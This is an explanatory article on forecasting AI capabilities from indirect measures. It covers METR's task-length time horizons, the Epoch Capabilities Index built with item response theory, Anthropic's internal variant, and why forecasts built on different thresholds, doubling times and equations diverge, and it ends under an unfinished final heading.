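# Forecasting AI capabilities from indirect evidence when forecasting models disagree

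## Why AI forecasts rest on indirect measures

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability and how fast they will improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, describes four main methods: surveys of experts, prediction markets, projections from computing power, and extrapolation of observed trends. Surveys and markets collect people's judgements. Projection and extrapolation start from data, but those data rarely measure what the forecaster wants to know.

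Many forecasters now want to know when AI could do the work of AI research. The question matters because AI systems able to do that work could help build their own successors, which might speed up progress. Answering it requires estimating how good today's systems are at research, how good they would have to be, how fast they are improving, and how much of that improvement AI itself is already causing. None of these can be measured directly, so forecasters rely on test scores, records of how long people take to do tasks, estimates of the computing power used in training, and employees' opinions of how much faster they work with AI.

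Even inside access to an AI company may yield only indirect measures of its progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR found that the company's index of test results had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Employees who used the most capable internal system estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up AI research. The first compares the index's growth before and after October 2025, regardless of what caused the change. The second is an average of employees' guesses about how their work would have gone without the tools, and a company's progress depends on more than the output of individual employees.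 The sixfold gap between the figures therefore does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

### Proxies, links and two kinds of model

A *latent quantity* is something a forecast needs but nobody can measure directly, such as an AI system's general ability. A *proxy* is something observable that a forecaster uses to estimate it. The *link* is the assumed relation that converts the proxy into the latent quantity. Similarly, people use a thermometer by converting the height of a column of liquid into a temperature. Physicists can confirm that this conversion holds by checking the thermometer against other instruments, but AI forecasters mostly have to assume that their link holds.

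A *forecasting model* is a set of equations and assumptions that turns data into a projection of AI progress. The AI industry also uses "model" to mean a trained AI such as GPT-5 or Claude, and discussions of forecasts often need both senses in one sentence. Calling the trained AI an "AI system" helps avoid confusion.

### What forecasters can observe

The most common proxy is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best AI systems all score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them, which is called *saturation*. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On one widely used test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024 several systems had passed 86%, while human experts score roughly 90%. A forecaster who wants a long data series therefore has to join many short ones.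 The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from about 40 benchmarks. Newer and harder tests have not removed the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November capability update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it grows about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive systems. Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute, and the report estimates that this *algorithmic efficiency* improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so on these estimates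 it grows roughly 10- to 30-fold a year. The width of that range is due entirely to uncertainty about efficiency.

Effective compute is a latent quantity, although its name suggests a physical one. Showing that a new training method needs half the compute to reach the same ability requires a scale of ability, because someone must first decide what counts as the same. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this point in its August 2026 update when it switched the main display of its forecasting model from effective compute to the Epoch index.

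A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system is estimated to complete with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The hours describe the task's difficulty rather than how long the AI system runs. According to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

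Two of the AI Futures Project's forecasting milestones recur in current debate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines the *Automated Coder* as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The *Superhuman AI Researcher* extends the idea to research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Both definitions depend on what a company would choose if it had to. No company is likely to put this to the test, so observers would have to infer even that a milestone had been reached.

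### From an observed number to a date

To forecast from data when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster takes a measurement and converts it into an estimate of an ability that can't be observed directly. The forecaster then works out how fast that ability is growing, decides what level the milestone requires, and calculates when the ability will reach that level. Each step can introduce a different kind of error.

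Measurement error in the observed numbers can be large in this field. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these, and the other times were estimates. Even with the larger set, the upper bound on the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure. METR marks any measurement above 16 hours on that set as unreliable, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its calculations.

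The link introduces a different kind of error, which more data of the same kind will not remove. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need, so each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and stayed close to the assumed line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

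A link can also fail because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, while much research work can't be marked that way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which METR had AI systems design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The critic Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data on work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the benchmark trend implies.

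The latent quantity may also be several quantities rather than one. Relative to people, AI systems are far better at some things than at others. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single figure for "ability" averages over that spread, so it can rise quickly while the skill that a milestone depends on hardly improves.

The main danger in estimating the growth rate is choosing the wrong period to extrapolate from. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put recent growth in horizons at about 10-fold a year (doubling in just under four months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling in about seven and a half months). It also predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The data do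 not settle which period the future will resemble, so forecasters have to choose.

Measurement error has comparatively little effect on the trend in time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the slope of the trend stays the same. The analysis could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

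Forecasters set thresholds mostly by judgement, because the milestone lies beyond the existing data and no past measurement can establish what level of ability it requires. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

A forecast date depends on uncertain indirect measures and also on how fast development proceeds. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government restricts training or a company delays it, such a date can be wrong even if the reasoning about AI's abilities is sound.

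### How small disagreements grow

Some arithmetic shows how far these errors can carry. The figures are illustrative and are nobody's forecast. Suppose that the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours and that horizons double at a constant pace. The wait is then

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ 16 hours).

One forecaster thinks a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, would be enough for the milestone, while another would require 2,000 hours, a working year. Either might expect the horizon to double every four months or every seven.

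| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

The shortest and longest answers are almost three years apart, even though everyone in the example agrees about today's AI systems. The effects of the two disagreements also compound. Starting from the 14-month answer, the slower doubling time alone adds about 10 months and the higher threshold alone adds about 14. Together they add 35, because the slower pace applies to the extra doublings too.

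An error in the starting level has a milder effect, because it moves the forecast date by the same amount however distant the threshold is. If the true horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower than 16 hours, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, which is five months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. An error in the doubling time moves the date further as the threshold gets more distant. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, warns that with any exponential, small changes in pace can make a dramatic difference to when things happen.

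### Four sources of divergence

Two forecasts may disagree because they use different targets, proxies, parameter values or equations. Identifying the source of the disagreement helps determine which evidence is relevant to it.

Forecasters with different targets may not disagree. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it visibly affects the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Answers to such surveys also shift with the wording, so some of that 69-year gap may not reflect considered views. Different definitions don't explain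 all disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Forecasts of the same target can differ when they use different *proxies*. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made three estimates of when the Automated Coder would arrive, one from time horizons, one from how much AI speeds up programmers, and one from AI companies' revenue. The three dates were close together, which its forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would give, because the same people chose the parameters each time and acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

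Forecasters who agree on the target, the proxy and the equations can still choose different *parameter values*. The choice between four and seven months in the table is one such disagreement. The choice between 167 and 2,000 hours is another if both forecasters mean the same milestone; otherwise, they disagree about the target. Where data run out, forecasters often choose values by intuition. At the AI Futures Project, a colleague of Daniel Kokotajlo's listed the parameters on which the two of them differed over the Automated Coder, then attributed the biggest remaining gap to "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents would reach that milestone.

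Different *equations* are the hardest source of disagreement to spot, because two forecasting models can use the same current horizon, current doubling time and threshold and still predict different dates. The table assumes a constant doubling time, but many forecasters expect faster growth, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project reports strong disagreement over how much faster, enough to produce vastly different predictions. Suppose that the next doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The working-year threshold then arrives after about 36 months, a year sooner than the 49 months in the table, and every threshold, however high, arrives within 70 months.

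## Putting scores from many tests on one scale

Because benchmarks saturate quickly, systems from different generations rarely take the same tests. A table in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists results on three sets of maths problems: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and the much harder FrontierMath. No system in the table has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. The older systems would have scored about zero on FrontierMath, and the newer ones close to full marks on GSM8K.

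Averaging whatever scores each system has can rank systems wrongly, because a strong system tested on hard benchmarks can average lower than a weak one tested on easy benchmarks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) measured this error in simulations, where the true ranking is known. Ranking by simple average matched the true order exactly when the data were complete, but the rank correlation fell from 1 to 0.24 as more scores went missing and the tests differed more in difficulty. A method called *item response theory* kept the correlation above 0.99 throughout, though only on simulated data.

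### From exam papers to benchmarks

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different tests. It assumes that each answer depends on the student's ability and two properties of the question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes these as the question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. The simplest version, the Rasch model, leaves out discrimination. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) applies this version to AI systems. The chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

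Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, moved this idea from single questions to whole benchmarks. Their formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

*C* is the AI system's capability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how fast the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard has a shallow slope, because systems gain points on it gradually. The expected score is 50% when *C* equals *D*. It levels off near 100% when *C* is far above *D* and near 0% when *C* is far below *D*, which is how the formula represents saturation.

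Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. A computer adjusts every *C*, *D* and α together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The fit uses no release dates or figures for training compute, so any trend over time in the results was not built in.

### A worked example

Suppose that three systems have taken two tests between them. The scores are invented.

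| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 50% | not taken |
| System Y | 88% | 27% |
| System Z | not taken | 73% |

X and Z have no test in common. We assume for now that both slopes are 1 and set the difficulty of the easy test at 0. The formula can be rearranged to convert a score *p* into the distance between capability and difficulty: *C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / α.

X scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is 0. Y scored 88% on the same test, which puts its capability 2 units higher, at 2. Y scored 27% on the hard test, so its capability is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, which must be 3. Z scored 73% on the hard test, which puts its capability 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 4. Z is therefore 4 units more capable than X. For the tests they skipped, the formula gives expected scores of about 5% for X on the hard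 test and 98% for Z on the easy one.

Only Y links the two tests, and one shared system is not really enough. If the slope of the hard test were 0.5 instead of 1, the same four scores would put the test's difficulty at 4 and Z's ability at 6, and the fit would be just as perfect. To determine the slope, a second system of different ability has to take both tests. A system that scored 73% on the easy test would have an ability of 1, and its expected score on the hard test would be 12% with a slope of 1 but 18% with a slope of 0.5.

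The bridging scores also have to be well away from 0% and 100%. One percentage point corresponds to 0.04 units of capability between 50% and 51%, but 0.7 units between 98% and 99%, where a single mislabelled question can greatly change a system's estimated capability. Real bridging scores are often near the extremes. In the table mentioned above, only five systems have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five got 82% or more on GSM8K and 7% or less on OTIS Mock AIME. Linking the two tests must therefore depend on other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

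Ho and colleagues dropped every system with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. When they relaxed the rule, the results looked much the same, but more systems got implausible positions on the scale.

### What is arbitrary about the numbers

The example arbitrarily gave the easy test a difficulty of 0. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would change no expected score, because only differences between them enter the formula. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten would also leave the scores unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

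Changing the zero point of the scale changes the ratio between two models' scores, so GPT-5 scoring 1.66 times as high as GPT-4 doesn't mean it is 1.66 times as capable. Ratios between differences stay the same whatever the zero point and unit. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is always 1.9 times as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The same is true of the ratio between two growth rates, which is why people who look for an acceleration in these indices report the ratio of two slopes.

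### The trend and its extrapolation

The most capable systems improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend three years from the time of writing and forecast a score of about 4.4 units by October 2028. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Growth in training compute could slow, or AI could start to speed up research.

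The results also depend on the starting date. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards because earlier scores are sparse. Including the older data lowers estimated growth to 0.42 units a year and the forecast for 2028 to about 3.8 units.

A score of 4.4 means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues also looked for a way to convert scores into METR's time horizons. Across the systems that have both measures, the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58), which accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. At a growth rate of 0.55 units a year, horizons double about every four months. For October 2028, the paper gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. The formula produces that figure only if a week is counted as 168 hours, so the horizon is well over a year in working time. Any error in the conversion grows as scores move further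 from those of the systems used to fit it.

### Looking for a sudden acceleration

If AI began to speed up its own development, the change might show up in a long capability series. To find out how quickly, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores, with realistic gaps and noise, for a scenario in which capability growth suddenly doubles. They ran the method on these scores and fitted two straight lines to the results, joined at the best-fitting date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later line was steep enough compared with the earlier one. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months.

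The method also raised alarms in simulations with no acceleration. Its false positive rate averaged 38%, and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if it never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024. Growth was 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold. The break is more credible than the false positive rate alone would suggest, because METR's time horizons appear to speed up at about the same time, and because systems trained to reason at length before answering, a plausible cause, arrived a few months later. But the agreement with METR is weaker support than it looks, as *General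 capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out. Developers and benchmark designers respond to each other, so both series may share one measurement artefact. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares a wider range of growth curves, from a straight line to an exponential.

### The public index

Epoch AI turned the method into a running index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code.

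The ECI uses two AI systems as anchors instead of WinoGrande. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. They are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 13 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four and a half months, which is close to the result of the paper's own conversion.

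Slopes matter more in practice than the toy example suggests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a system needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. At the pace of 13 points a year, that rise would take about a year on ARC-AGI and almost three on WeirdML, so WeirdML would stay informative for longer.

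The current version estimates a range of plausible values for each system instead of a single best one. The published score is the mean of that range, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchors have no interval because they are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes how uncertain a system's position is relative to them. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong or the benchmarks are poorly chosen. To qualify, a system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which is sensible because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little.

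Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so a system's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Two forecasts that cite "the ECI" may therefore use slightly different scores for the same systems.

### Is ability one number?

The formula assumes that a single number can describe each system's capability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false but ask whether it is still useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's expected scores account for 81% of the variation in the actual scores, so a single number captures most of what these tests measure.

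The exceptions tend to be systems that are much better at some kinds of task than others. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o3-mini on its medium setting and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning both have an ECI of 138.6, but o3-mini got 64% on the competition maths problems and Claude got 40%. An earlier analysis that Ho and colleagues cite found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is general ability, and the second, nicknamed "Claudiness", is strong coding combined with weak vision and maths. Specialised systems fit a single scale even less well. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny programming model, has an ECI of 84.5 and got 35% on GSM8K, while the more general Falcon-7B has an ECI of 95 and got 7%.

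Forecasters need scores for particular skills because milestones such as the Automated Coder depend on them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly meets this need. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each system's capability using only its maths or software benchmarks. A system with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on maths as a typical system with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher on software than on the general index, while the maths shortfall has shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

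But these versions can't show whether software skill is growing faster than maths skill, because Epoch AI scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. This scaling removes the long-run difference that would be most useful for forecasting automated coding.

Adding dimensions creates its own problem, because the model has to estimate more unknowns from the same scores. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four and places groups of humans on the same scales. On its fluid intelligence axis, AI systems have probably passed average people, and they would pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028 if the trend were a straight line. But in this case the scores don't determine all the unknowns. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moves those dates by anything from a few months to years.

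Equal steps on the index may not be equal gains either. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, where 15 points near the bottom of the scale and 15 points near the top don't represent the same amount of intelligence. A check by Ho and colleagues lends this some support. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. The data therefore do not strongly favour either shape, but the choice of shape affects the spacing between systems near the top or bottom of a test. A forecaster who extrapolates a linear trend in ECI points is relying on that spacing.

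### Which tests, and who trained for them

Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by randomly dropping some and refitting the model 100 times. The growth rate changed little, with a median of 0.54 units a year and 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one benchmark. But the method can't detect a bias in the whole collection, because every random subset also favours mathematics, reasoning and tasks that are easy to mark. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, for example, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cyber version.

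Using whole-benchmark scores also means that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would count it twice, even though no system had answered any extra questions. Data on individual questions would fix this, but for many benchmarks nobody publishes that data.

Developers can also train their systems for the tests they expect to report. Ho and colleagues sorted recent benchmarks by whether a leading company had ever published a result on them, then estimated capabilities separately from each group. Systems scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, and a published result is a crude sign that a company trained for the test. Epoch AI sees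 some evidence that developers of open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise harder for benchmarks, so the index may understate how far those systems trail closed ones. Training for benchmarks would not change the trend if the amount stayed constant, but it would look like faster progress if it intensified from year to year.

Missing scores do the most harm at the frontier. Developers choose which results to publish, so Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. Neither step helps when a benchmark is so new that almost every system scores near zero on it. The fit then has data only from the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that it overestimates the benchmark's difficulty as a result. The scale is therefore least certain for the newest systems and the hardest tests, which are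 the starting point for forecasts.

### Anthropic's private version

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced its own variant, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI applies the same formula to about 300 systems, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A private collection like this can include unreleased systems, and outsiders can't train for tests they have never seen.

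However, only a few systems and benchmarks connect Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, and Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars.

Anthropic uses the index mainly to look for changes of pace. Much like Ho and colleagues, it fits one line to the earlier record-setting systems and another to the later ones, then takes the ratio of the two slopes. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier systems marked the break. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a later Anthropic statement that the earlier trend rested on eight systems and rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only 1.0 point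 above. With so few systems, a single strong one can change the slope, and METR's more recent figure of a 1.9-fold speed-up comes from the same index.

Anthropic says benchmark selection is its greatest uncertainty. A different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Anthropic reran the fit on random subsets, but as with the public index, the subsets all come from one collection of benchmarks. Testing a different selection would require the internal scores, which Anthropic does not publish.

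Anthropic released the AECI values only as a plot, so for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* a statistical consultant had to read the numbers off it. The same post reports that Anthropic first anchored the scale to the wrong system, because it had released two under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are 3.6 points apart on the public index. The error distorted the published values but not the slope ratio, since changing the zero point and unit affects both slopes equally. Anthropic corrected it with the next release.

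Comparing systems' AECI scores with their public ECI scores would be one way to check whether the two indices rank systems alike. There was no public ECI score to compare for Mythos Preview, the system that prompted the AECI. Epoch AI lists an early version of it with a cyber score but no general score.

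## Task length as a measure of ability, and how it compares with real work

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the benchmark, unlike a point on the Epoch index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The AI Futures Project has since called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems. Witkin quotes and disputes that judgment in *Against the METR graph*.

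### How METR calculates a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR has used since January 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person a few seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take a person from about a minute to 30 hours. The last five come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take a person at least eight hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an eight-hour task in which the goal is to write custom code for graphics chips that speeds up a program for testing share trades on past data, without losing any of the program's functions.

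METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is 4 hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

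The AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR (2026), in an analysis by its researcher Alexander Barry, gives the curve that METR fits to these results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes people. METR fits *h* and β separately for each AI system, choosing the values that make its actual passes and failures most likely. The curve has the same S shape as the one behind the Epoch index, but METR bases a task's difficulty on human times instead of estimating it from AI scores.

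Under the formula, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h* / *t*)^β. The odds are even when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an AI system passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall sixteenfold as the length rises sixteenfold, so β is 1. The odds at one hour therefore equal *h* divided by one hour, so *h* is 4 hours. The 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or one hour.

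The fitted curve only approximates the real results. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To calculate the confidence interval, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even when that length is its 50% horizon. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% therefore came from differences between tasks.

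The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on β. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% would give roughly 20 seconds, which is not a credible estimate. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result.

### From seven months to under four

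In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That figure still appears in forecasts, but it is now mainly of historical interest. When METR recalculated with the larger task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for systems released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new mix of tasks explains some of the change.

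The latest figures come from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

AI progress has already outpaced forecasts based on the older trend. In April 2026, Lee calculated that if task length doubled every six or seven months, AI systems would reach 40-hour tasks in 2027. METR reported that a system had reached that length in November 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the task set changed, but a system on the slower trend would still have been well short of 40 hours.

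The same update included work that calls for judgement, where the results were much weaker. In one trial, AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised, and welcomed the move to more creative evaluations.

### Where the test runs out

For Opus 4.6, the interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a system's ability, METR needs both tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. No task took people more than 30 hours, so the tasks did little to limit the upper end of the interval. Before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, the estimate was about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

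Near the top of the scale, failing more short tasks can raise a system's estimated horizon. Suppose we drop the 16-hour tasks from the invented example above and add some one-minute tasks. A system with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 should pass 99.6% of the one-minute tasks, and if it does, the fit still gives 4 hours. But if it passes only 95%, the curve has to be flatter to go through both remaining points, and the 50% horizon rises almost tenfold, to 38 hours.

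Opus 4.6 shows a milder form of the same effect. When Barry replaced its results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable changes to the analysis by METR also lowered the 50% figure:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Other curve shapes | as low as about 8 hours |
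| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours, with great uncertainty |

The drop when only private tasks are counted comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, which is public. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on RE-Bench's few tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the tasks may suit the model's strengths.

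Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks that look longest are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, so a system that passes them gets too much credit unless the result is corrected for timing errors. All these results lie inside the published interval, but nearly all are below 12 hours, so that figure is probably somewhat high.

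The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so it would be hard to show from METR's test alone that Mythos Preview was the better system, although other benchmarks leave little doubt that it was.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to time. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers could take a month off to do it. This is presumably why the November update relies on estimated times for its longest tasks.

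The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which was published in July 2026 and doesn't need a pass mark. It is the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement, with the AI system being better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI systems started from an already highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 each, and had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best of them, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%. The cost of the human work is very uncertain because it comes from two interviews and an AI system's estimates.

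### Estimating one proxy from another

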